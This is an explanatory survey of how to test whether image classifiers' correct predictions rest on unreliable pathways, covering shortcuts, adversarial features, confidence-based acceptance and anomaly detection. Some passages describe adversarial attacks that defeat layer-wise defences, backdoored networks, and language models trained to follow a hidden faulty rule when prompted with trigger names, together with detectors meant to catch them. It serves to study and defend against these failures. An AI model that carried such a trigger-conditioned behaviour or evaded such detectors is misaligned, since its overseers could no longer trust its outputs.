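The altered pictures' representations matched the guide's less closely in other layers. When the researchers reconstructed pictures from the representations, early layers still resembled the source, and the guide usually began to appear at the layer the attack had targeted. Matching an early layer required allowing larger changes to the picture. The match also depended on the network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually did not give them the guide's label.

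A defence can use this difference by checking several layers together. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares an input with its nearest training pictures at each layer, and tests this defence against an imitation attack. Because the defence checks the first layer too, the attack has to start there. It chooses the guide from another class whose first-layer representation is already closest to the source's, then tries to match that representation. Tracking which cluster an input falls into at each layer could similarly reveal a simpler imitation, for example if the path began like a cat's and ended like a bus's. Such checks give the adversary more to match, but a tester can measure the protection they provide only by attacking all the checked layers at once.

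## Testing whether a correct prediction rests on an unreliable pathway

A network's activations for a picture can look typical of cats in every layer and still depend on something other than the cat. A pathway inside the network is unreliable if it gives the right answer but depends on something that fails under changes the user expects. Whether a pathway is unreliable therefore depends on the user. A network that uses the kitchen floor to recognise a white cat may be reliable for a camera fixed in that kitchen, but not for one carried outdoors.

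A pathway can be unreliable in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: the route is steady but the cue is wrong | The network labels any animal on a kitchen floor "cat". | Remove or swap the cue, or measure accuracy by subgroup. |
| Fragile route: a small internal disturbance changes the answer | The activations for this cat are close to ones that give "dog". | Add noise to the activations. |
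| Unusual route: the activations are unlike those of training pictures of the class | The answer is "cat", but hardly any training cat took this route. | Compare each layer with training pictures of the predicted class. |

### Cats with red patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a shortcut to test whether *Cluster Paths* could reveal it. They trained a small convolutional network on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, with a red patch on cats and a blue patch on dogs 90% of the time. The remaining pictures, judging by the reported counts, had patches of random colours. The network classified 96.5% of test pictures correctly when the patches followed the same rule, but only 54% when the colours were random.

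A classifier that applied the colour rule and guessed when the rule didn't help would score about 95% on the first test and 50% on the second. Anything the network had learned about the animals therefore added only a few percentage points to its accuracy.

The researchers then grouped the activations in four layers into clusters and recorded each picture's path. Nearly all of the 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths:

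| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

The pictures that broke the colour rule are the most informative, because they show that the path depended on the patch even when the patch was paired with the wrong animal. Only two pictures on the first path had a patch that wasn't blue, so at least 50 of its 52 cats had blue patches. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the second path had red ones.

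A summary score such as path purity, the share of pictures that belong to the most common class on their path, would have hidden this reliance on colour. Purity was 0.96 on the normal test set, which looks like a good result, and 0.54 with random colours. It fell because the activations still followed the colours, which no longer matched the classes. In every layer examined, more than 90% of the 75 training pictures nearest to a picture with red patches also had red patches.

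The results of this experiment suggest that a stable path can still be unreliable, although Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not measure path agreement. A change that leaves the patch intact, such as slight noise over the animal, should also leave the path intact. A tester making such changes would find high path agreement and almost no loss of accuracy until the patches changed colour.

A changed path may also be harmless, because a network can have redundant evidence for the same answer. When the researchers added noise to the pictures given to their hair-colour network, about a third of the layer assignments changed over one range of noise levels, but accuracy stayed above 85%. They suggest that redundancy explains this, although the arbitrary borders between clusters could also explain part of the result.

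| | The evidence holds under the expected changes | The evidence fails under the expected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Path unchanged | Reliable: slight noise leaves the cat's ears visible, and the network still uses them. | Unreliable: the network still uses the patch. |
| Path changed | Harmless: a hand covers the ears, and the network uses the whiskers. | Unreliable: a hand covers the ears, and the network uses the kitchen floor. |

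Path agreement shows only which row a picture belongs in. To find the column, the tester has to change the evidence itself.

### Removing or swapping the cue

Researchers often call the use of a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions. He couldn't answer when their faces were out of his sight.

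*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a real horse classifier. The researchers compared a neural network pretrained on other images with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older method. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels. The horse and rider received the largest shares of the neural network's score, but the largest shares of the Fisher vector classifier's score went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

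Changing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognize horses. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered its score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag predicted "horse" in the data both classifiers trained on, but only one of them used it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data that becomes a shortcut only if a model relies on it. Searching the data for suspicious correlations therefore gives cues to test but doesn't prove that the model has a fault.

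Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's relevance maps by similarity and found that the network also relied on a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected the maps one by one.

A tester who doesn't know what the cue might be can instead remove the evidence that ought to matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two examples. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some COVID-19 classifiers were as accurate as before. Liu and colleagues used only the silent segments of recordings to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, with nearly 100% accuracy. Both tests show that something other than the intended evidence is enough for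 a correct answer, but they don't identify the cue.

### When the network reroutes

Removing evidence can also mislead. Suppose a network recognises the white cat by its ears but could also recognise it by its whiskers. If the tester blacks out the ears, the network still answers "cat" by using the whiskers, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the ears didn't matter. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) use the term "pathway rerouting" for reaching the same answer through features that did not support the original one.

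Saliency maps rank pixels by their importance to a prediction. Two tests check these rankings by recording only the network's output. The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels first, and if the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good map should make confidence rise quickly.

Zhang and McMillan optimised maps solely for the insertion test. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, these maps scored 0.849, while the best established method scored 0.566. They then identified the channels that supported each original prediction by switching off the most important ones until the network's confidence had halved. With those channels off during the insertion test, the new maps kept 82% of their score, while maps from other methods kept only 38 to 46%. Switching off the same number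 of random channels made almost no difference. Most of the new maps' high score therefore came from other routes through the network. The same optimisation could also make ResNet-50 give a requested label for an all-black picture, for 97% of the labels tried.

Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit only for insertion. The new maps did badly on deletion, so a tester who ran both tests would have had reason to suspect them. But deletion can still lead to the mistake in the cat's ears example because, like insertion, it doesn't record which features produced the remaining confidence.

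The channel test also has limits. Setting channels to zero can create activations that no picture would produce, and a similar test on a vision transformer didn't distinguish the new maps from those of two established methods.

Similarly, unchanged accuracy with the lungs covered shows that the classifiers could do without the lungs, but they may still have used them when visible. Swapping a cue is easier to interpret than removing it. When a cat has a blue patch, the patch and the animal support different answers, so the prediction shows which has more influence.

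### Accuracy by subgroup

A tester can often find such conflicts in existing pictures instead of making new ones. The standard test is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds in the training set are on the matching background, while the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

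In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 60% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. Suppose such a network is right on 99% of the pictures with matching backgrounds. Its accuracy would then be 97% on data with the training mix but 79.5% on an even mix. The first figure is high because only 5% of the pictures in the training mix have mismatched backgrounds.

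Small subgroups also make the measurement imprecise. With 56 pictures, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Pasting the same birds onto both backgrounds gives more pictures and a direct comparison. For photographs whose objects haven't been cut out by hand, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to separate the object from the background using coarse annotations of 287 pictures. The method is meant to produce training data, but a tester could also use the swapped pictures.

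Subgroup accuracy can also reveal shortcuts that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible medical cues, such as chest drains and surgical skin markings, and traces left by a particular hospital or make of MRI scanner. To test for these traces, the tester needs only a record of where each image came from. Shortcuts are a particular risk in medical data, which are often scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that when data are scarce, a single shortcut is more likely to dominate training, and there are more likely to be too few patients without the cue to correct it.

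### Shortcuts in foundation models

A foundation model is trained on broad data so that other developers can build on its representations, but those developers can also inherit its shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all of them negative cases, with a public GitHub collection of both positive and negative cases.

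The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It was right on every NIH picture, where "negative" was always the correct answer. On the GitHub pictures, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the 25 negative cases as COVID-19. With so few cases, the margin of error on that 40% is about 19 points, but even a rate of 21% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

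To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which parts of two pictures led a model to represent them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 cases, the similarity came from text-like annotations on the X-rays. The original CLIP also relied on text, matching two garbage trucks by a printed logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered copies of the same unlabelled picture, used the truck itself. But for photographs of fish, all three models relied on the people in the pictures.

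The researchers then trained simple classifiers on each model's representations and tested them on changed data:

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP with text channels removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
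| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is the clearest. Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, and removing the channels in an early layer that responded most to text nearly eliminated the loss. This method, called ablation, disables particular units to test whether a behaviour depends on them. The fish result is harder to interpret because the test with people used a different selection of pictures, which may have been more difficult. The supervised network also lost 2 points on that test, so only the loss beyond that suggests a shortcut.

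Activation patching is a more precise alternative to ablation. In the example of cats and dogs with coloured patches, a tester could run the same cat picture through the network twice, once with a red patch and once with a blue one, and copy the activations of a few units from the blue run into the red run. If the answer changes to "dog", those units carry the colour information that decides the answer. Unlike zeros inserted by ablation, the copied activations come from a real picture, although the combination may still be unnatural. Such tests are still rare for medical transformers. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the parts of a chest X-ray model that respond to annotations, and its authors know of no earlier work that identified the components behind a shortcut in a medical vision transformer.

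An ablation can also show that a model doesn't need a suspicious cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes PathoROB, a test of 20 models for tissue slides from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The same review reports that Zhang (2026) removed much of the hospital information from the representations of one such model, UNI, with little effect on disease detection. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease. The review warns that removing such information can also suppress real differences between groups of patients.

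Kauffmann and colleagues found another shortcut in detectors of manufacturing defects. One simple detector measured how far an image's pixel values were from those in images of defect-free products. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the images that properly smooths fine detail, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, because the detector had relied on fine pixel noise that the new method removed. They say they were the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it studied.

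### Noise inside the network

A network can use the right cue and still be close to a wrong answer. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, test for this by adding noise to the activations and leaving the picture and weights unchanged:

$$\tilde{a}_l = \phi(z_l) + \sigma\,\xi_l$$

Here $\phi(z_l)$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$, $\xi_l$ is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The tester adds the noise after every activation function, runs the same picture many times, and records how often the network outputs each label. The escape noise is the smallest $\sigma$ at which the original label appears in half the runs or fewer. If the network outputs "cat" in 100% of runs at $\sigma = 0.1$, 80% at 0.2 and 45% at 0.3, the escape noise is between 0.2 and 0.3.

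Ren and colleagues compared two pictures of horses from CIFAR-10. For a typical horse, "horse" was still the dominant answer at σ = 0.2. For an unusual one, the answer began to change to "bird" or "aeroplane" at lower noise. Across ImageNet and CIFAR-100, pictures with low escape noise tended to have high memorisation scores. A picture's memorisation score is the chance that a network classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the chance when it isn't. Measuring memorisation requires training many networks, while measuring escape noise requires only one.

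Confidence doesn't fully explain these results, since average confidence rose during training while escape noise hardly changed. The researchers also trained networks on data with different shares of random labels. Average escape noise fell steadily as that share grew, but noise added to the pictures or weights showed no consistent trend.

The evidence links escape noise to how typical a training picture is, but it doesn't yet show that correct predictions with low escape noise are more likely to fail after a rotation or a change of camera. Noise can also push activations into states that no picture could produce. Ren and colleagues consider this an advantage for exploring a network, but it means some predictions may look fragile for reasons that never arise in use.

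Like the distance between two representations, escape noise depends on the scale of the activations, so testers shouldn't compare it between networks.

A high escape noise doesn't rule out a shortcut. The network trained on coloured patches would probably have high escape noise for most pictures, because thousands of them share the same strong cue. Very strong noise might still reveal some shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tested backdoored networks, in which an attacker has planted a shortcut by adding training pictures that pair a trigger, such as a small pattern, with a chosen label. At σ so high that the answer no longer depended on the picture, ordinary networks gave a range of labels, while backdoored ones nearly always gave the attacker's label. The effect was weaker in vision transformers, and the researchers did not test shortcuts that arise by accident.

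### Routes that few training pictures took

A tester can look for an unusual route by checking how many of a picture's nearest training pictures in each layer belong to the predicted class, or how many training pictures share its cluster path. Typicality scores, which help decide whether to accept a prediction, use the same idea. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's hair-colour network, the path 2→2→4→2 contained only eight pictures. The network labelled all eight as blond, but the dataset's labels disagreed on four. The hair was very light brown in all eight, so some of the dataset's labels may have been wrong.

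In a large network, rare paths are normal. For the vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the pictures, and the rest were spread over nearly 28,000 paths. A tester who treated every path outside the top 1,000 as a warning would flag more than half of the pictures. A rare path is useful evidence only if correct predictions on rare paths become wrong more often than other correct predictions when the pictures change, so the tester has to measure whether they do.

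### Features that people can't see

The tests for shortcuts assume that someone can tell a wrong cue from a right one. That is difficult for patterns that people can't perceive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations work by changing such patterns, and that the patterns really do predict the label. Let a feature $\phi$ give a number for each class, with $\phi_y(x)$ the number for the correct class. The feature is useful if this number is high enough on average, and robustly useful if it stays high enough when an adversary makes the worst allowed change:

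$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{useful:} &\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\phi_y(x)] \ge c \\
\text{robustly useful:} &\quad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,\phi_y(x+\delta)\Big] \ge c'
\end{aligned}
$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features with the following experiment:

1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and use PGD to change it slightly until a trained network answers "deer".
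2. Label the altered picture "deer", although a person still sees a cat.
3. Do the same for all the other classes, moving each one to the next class in the list.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary test pictures correctly more often than chance. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have labeled ordinary cats "deer". The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur with deer in ordinary pictures.

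On this view, a pathway that uses these patterns is fragile but not wrong. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. A network that relied on the tag in the horse photographs would have passed the same test. Testing the new network on pictures from another source, such as the re-collected CIFAR-10, would be more informative. If its accuracy collapsed there, the patterns would be accidents of the dataset.

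*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept that non-robust features exist but argue that they explain only some adversarial images. They call the others adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a single network. To separate the two, they train four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a pattern in the data should affect these networks too, whereas one that exploits a bug should hardly affect them.

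The researchers also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of standard adversarial pictures made with a budget of 16/255 still received the attacker's label. When the perturbations were "bugs", designed not to affect other networks, only 3.9% of the pictures kept the attacker's label, and 85.7% received the correct label again. Training a network on pictures with bugs and the attacker's labels did not teach it to classify ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones relied mainly on non-robust features.

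Crawford and colleagues describe the difference as a matter of degree. Their test can also mislead, because networks with the same design and training data may share a blind spot, which would then look like a property of the data.

Crawford and colleagues also challenge another result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, so that ordinary training on it would produce a robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the dataset still contained non-robust features.

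Whether to trust a prediction depends on how the inputs are expected to change. A pathway that uses non-robust features is unreliable if an adversary can alter the picture, but it may work well for years if nobody does and the camera stays the same. Its reliability with a new camera is unknown until someone tests it, since even a better way of shrinking the pictures made the defect detector much worse.

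## Deciding which individual predictions to accept

A hospital that uses a neural network to read scans has to decide whether to accept each answer or pass the scan to a radiologist. The simplest rule is to accept an answer when the network's confidence reaches a threshold. This rule can fail when the scans change, because the network's confidence may fall for correct answers and rise for wrong ones. The hospital can measure both effects in advance with labelled scans if it records the results for each scan.

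### Paired records

Wei and colleagues, whose paired records match each clean prediction with the altered one, name the five outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | Right | Right |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Right |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Wrong, with the same label |
| Changed error | Wrong | Wrong, with a different label |

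Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures before and after a change. It gets 830 right both times, 70 right only before, 50 right only after, and 50 wrong both times. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, because the 50 corrections offset most of the 70 new errors, but at least 120 answers have changed. If the 50 pictures it got wrong both times all received a different wrong label after the change, 170 answers have changed.

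Even all five counts can leave out what matters for acceptance. In an example from Wei and colleagues, two pictures belong to the same class, here "cat", and the system accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.8. Before the change, the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.2 for "cat" means 0.8 for "dog". There are two ways to match the results:

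| Matching | One picture | The other picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 → 0.6: still right, but no longer accepted | 0.6 → 0.2: a rejected right answer becomes an accepted error |
| B | 0.9 → 0.2: an accepted right answer becomes an accepted error | 0.6 → 0.6: still right and still rejected |

Both matchings give one retained-correct prediction, one harmful flip and one accepted error. An accepted correct answer becomes an accepted error only in matching B. A developer can count accepted errors from the altered pictures alone, but needs each one paired with its original to find out where those errors came from.

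Wei and colleagues worked out how much of this a reader could recover from a report that lists every prediction before and after but doesn't match them by picture. If the report also gives the number of pictures in each class that were classified correctly both times, the other four counts don't help determine how many correct answers lost acceptance. They can narrow the range for the number of accepted answers that became accepted errors, and did so in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition that the researchers checked. Storing the matched predictions gives both numbers exactly.

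### Choosing pictures for physical tests

Paired results can also help a developer decide which pictures to test under real conditions. Wei and colleagues studied recapture, in which a camera photographs a picture from a screen or a print. They made 18 copies of each original by applying nine artificial corruptions at two strengths, then ran 44 classifiers on the copies. For each original that a classifier got right, they averaged the probability it gave the correct label across the copies. They treated the pictures with the lowest averages as the riskiest.

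The figures below are the shares of all failures that a developer would find by testing the riskiest 20% of pictures under mild conditions. A developer who tested a random 20% would find about 20% of the failures.

| Pictures ranked by | Screen recapture | Print recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 copies with geometric or brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
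| Confidence on the original | 58% | 36% |

The gain over confidence is 9 points in both cases. It depends on how each picture responds. Wei and colleagues confirmed this by giving each picture the score of another picture from the same class, which lowered the AUROC of the ranking from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

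The advantage has limits. "Mild" includes any condition in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. Under the most extreme print conditions, the AUROC was 0.512. The evaluation used 500 original pictures on which the researchers had first explored the method, although the gains held up when they swapped the development and evaluation halves. The testing budget also excludes the computation needed to classify 18 extra copies of every picture.

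A deployed system could compute a similar average for each incoming picture, using the predicted label instead of the correct one. But Wei and colleagues tested whether a clean picture's score predicts a later failure, not whether the score can identify an error on a picture that has already changed.

### What confidence leaves out

A deployed system has no labels and usually no unaltered originals, so it can't use paired records or path agreement. It needs a score it can compute from the incoming image alone. Failure prediction means ranking a network's predictions so that correct ones score higher than wrong ones. The system then accepts predictions that score above a threshold. If it accepts 800 of 1,000 predictions and 24 of those 800 are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 3%.

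Confidence is the standard score for deciding which predictions to accept, and few alternatives beat it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared it with 18 other scores on shifted versions of ImageNet. For ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.854, and none of the other 18 did better. A method that measures distance to the nearest training pictures scored 0.494, slightly worse than guessing.

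But confidence is a single number computed from a long vector, so very different representations can have the same confidence. Suppose a representation has three values, and the output layer uses the first as the logit for "cat" and the second as the logit for "dog", but doesn't use the third. Softmax with two labels depends only on the difference between their logits, so confidence depends only on a representation's position along one direction in this space. The representations (3, 1, 0), (5, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 50) all give "cat" a confidence of 0.88, even if the third value never exceeded 2 in training.

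The representation in ViT-B/16 has 768 values. At any point in that space, confidence changes fastest in one direction, and a very small step in any of the 767 perpendicular directions leaves it almost unchanged. Shin and Kim call this a structural blind spot. Every smooth single-number score has just as many of these directions, so their existence doesn't show that they contain anything useful. Shin and Kim acknowledge that only experiments can show which of them help to predict errors.

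### How CANARY uses the representation

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, combines confidence with a measure of how typical the picture is of its predicted class. It requires no retraining:

1. Run the training pictures through the finished network and keep the penultimate-layer representations of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these representations vary most, using principal component analysis, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
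3. Compute the residual of a new picture and its distance to the 100th-nearest training residual of the predicted class.
4. Find the share of correctly classified validation pictures that have a larger distance, $s_r$, and the share that have no higher confidence than the new picture, $s_m$.
5. Combine the two shares into one score:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ is the value that best separates right from wrong answers on clean validation pictures. It determines how much the distance can affect the combined score. For example, a picture with $s_m = 0.5$ may be so unusual for its class that $s_r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.02. With a weight of 0.95, the combined score then drops as much as it would if $s_m$ fell to 0.42. With a weight of 0.70, the equivalent fall is to 0.13.

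CANARY removes the directions of greatest variation because they mostly separate the classes, which confidence already reflects. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 points, but only about 0.2 points of that gain remained once they combined the distance with confidence. But under a natural shift, on photographs selected because an ordinary network had misclassified them, comparison with the predicted class always helped, while comparison with the whole training set made ViT-B/16's ranking worse than confidence alone.

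The main test covered five networks, each on 77 shifted test sets. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 cases, judged by selective risk across all levels of coverage. It did so in 379 cases by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002.

These counts show that CANARY is rarely harmful, but the gains are often small. Its average AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 0.8545, compared with 0.8537 for confidence alone. Out of 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, it would rank eight more correctly. On EfficientNet-B4, where confidence was a weaker guide, AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406, or 88 more pairs. A weight of 0.95, which Shin and Kim report for networks whose confidence already ranks well, keeps the combined score close to confidence, so large losses are unlikely. Of the 385 cases, 375 come from the same 15 corruptions at five severities, so they are far from independent.

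CANARY helps more when a model's confidence is worse at separating right from wrong answers on clean pictures, so a developer can estimate the benefit beforehand. Of two ViT-B/16 versions that differed only in fine-tuning, the one whose confidence separated them less well gained 0.42 points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08. The method adds about 50 microseconds per picture and needs about 0.6 GB of storage for ImageNet, so even a small gain may be worth having.

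CANARY can't detect an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class. A shortcut can cause such errors. For example, a blond man whom the network labels as dark-haired may look to the network like any other dark-haired man.

### Unusual pictures and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying images that come from outside the training distribution. Most benchmarks for it use images of classes that the network never learned. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a teapot, any answer is wrong, so the system should always reject the image. A blurred cat should be rejected only if the network misclassifies it. A score that detects new classes well may therefore be poor at predicting which altered images of known classes the network will misclassify.

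*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both abilities in 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table gives average AUROCs for confidence, distance to the nearest training pictures, and GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations from many layers.

| Score | New classes against right answers | New classes against wrong answers | Right answers against wrong ones |
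|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest training pictures | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM detects pictures of new classes well, whether or not the network classifies the familiar pictures correctly, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, but it often fails to distinguish pictures of new classes from familiar ones that the network misclassified. This does little harm if the system should reject both.

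There is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network will be better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight sets of pictures with no ImageNet classes and found that detection first improved with clean accuracy and then declined. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Above that, it was −0.082, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so the evidence that higher accuracy makes detection worse is weak. The initial rise may reflect adversarial training more than accuracy itself, because most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial pictures.

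The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in detection scores, more than either factor alone. Several leading detectors worked best on the original ResNet-50, the usual network for developing and testing such methods, and lost much of their advantage on networks trained differently. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another network.

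In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether normal-looking representations go with accurate predictions. They trained 50 copies of a small ResNet on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then tested them on simulated images without the noise and on real radar images. They counted an image as an outlier if its representation was farther from its nearest neighbour in the training set than about 99% of the training images were from theirs.

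Across the 50 copies, the share of normal-looking images correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of four test sets, the real images taken at angles similar to those in training. The correlation was 0.36 on that set and 0.02 on real images taken from a much higher angle. The share of outliers is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models.

Deciding which of one model's predictions to accept is a different problem, and the results are mixed. Rainey and colleagues examined four of the copies closely. On the real images from similar angles, all four were more accurate on normal-looking images than on outliers. The least accurate copy was right on 76% of the normal-looking images and 52% of the outliers, so rejecting every outlier would avoid 194 errors but lose 212 right answers. On the simulated images without noise, the same rule would be useless for another copy, rejecting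 1,218 of 1,345 images and losing about 1,135 right answers to avoid 83 errors. The missing noise made the images look unusual without making them hard to classify.

### Tracking the error rate without labels

A system that accepts or rejects individual predictions can also monitor how often the network is wrong overall. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) do this in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* for networks that keep adapting during use, with low confidence as a stand-in for error. Suppose 6% of predictions on clean data were correct but fell below the confidence threshold. If 25% of new predictions fall below it, and correct ones below it still make up at most 6% of all predictions, then at least 19% of the new predictions must be wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

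The probability of a false alarm has a guaranteed limit, even though the monitor checks continuously. The guarantee depends on an assumption that could fail in fog. If fog made the network less confident about pictures it still classifies correctly, the assumption would break unless confident errors increased by at least as much. Confident errors also don't raise the estimate, so the monitor may not sound an alarm while accuracy falls. It therefore works best alongside occasional checks against labels.

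### Right answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a network produced by an abnormal internal process. In principle, it could catch an answer that is correct only because of an unreliable pathway. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), detection doesn't require a full description of how the network works, but it does require a way to decide what counts as one mechanism. Current methods for splitting activations into parts identify active features but not active mechanisms.

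Detectors start from a trusted set of examples that the network is known to process normally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the detector fits a normal distribution to a vector of internal measurements $x$ from these examples and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the trusted vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. If two uncorrelated measurements have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in one counts as much as a deviation of 50 in the other.

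Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a broader test of anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to detect when a model was following the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

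The results varied greatly by task and model. On all five kinds of arithmetic, the best detector for each model reached an AUROC of at least 0.97. On questions about city populations, the best AUROC was 0.987 for Mistral 7B but only 0.581 for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama had learned the faulty rule. No detector worked across all the tasks and models. Combining several detectors may not help much, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

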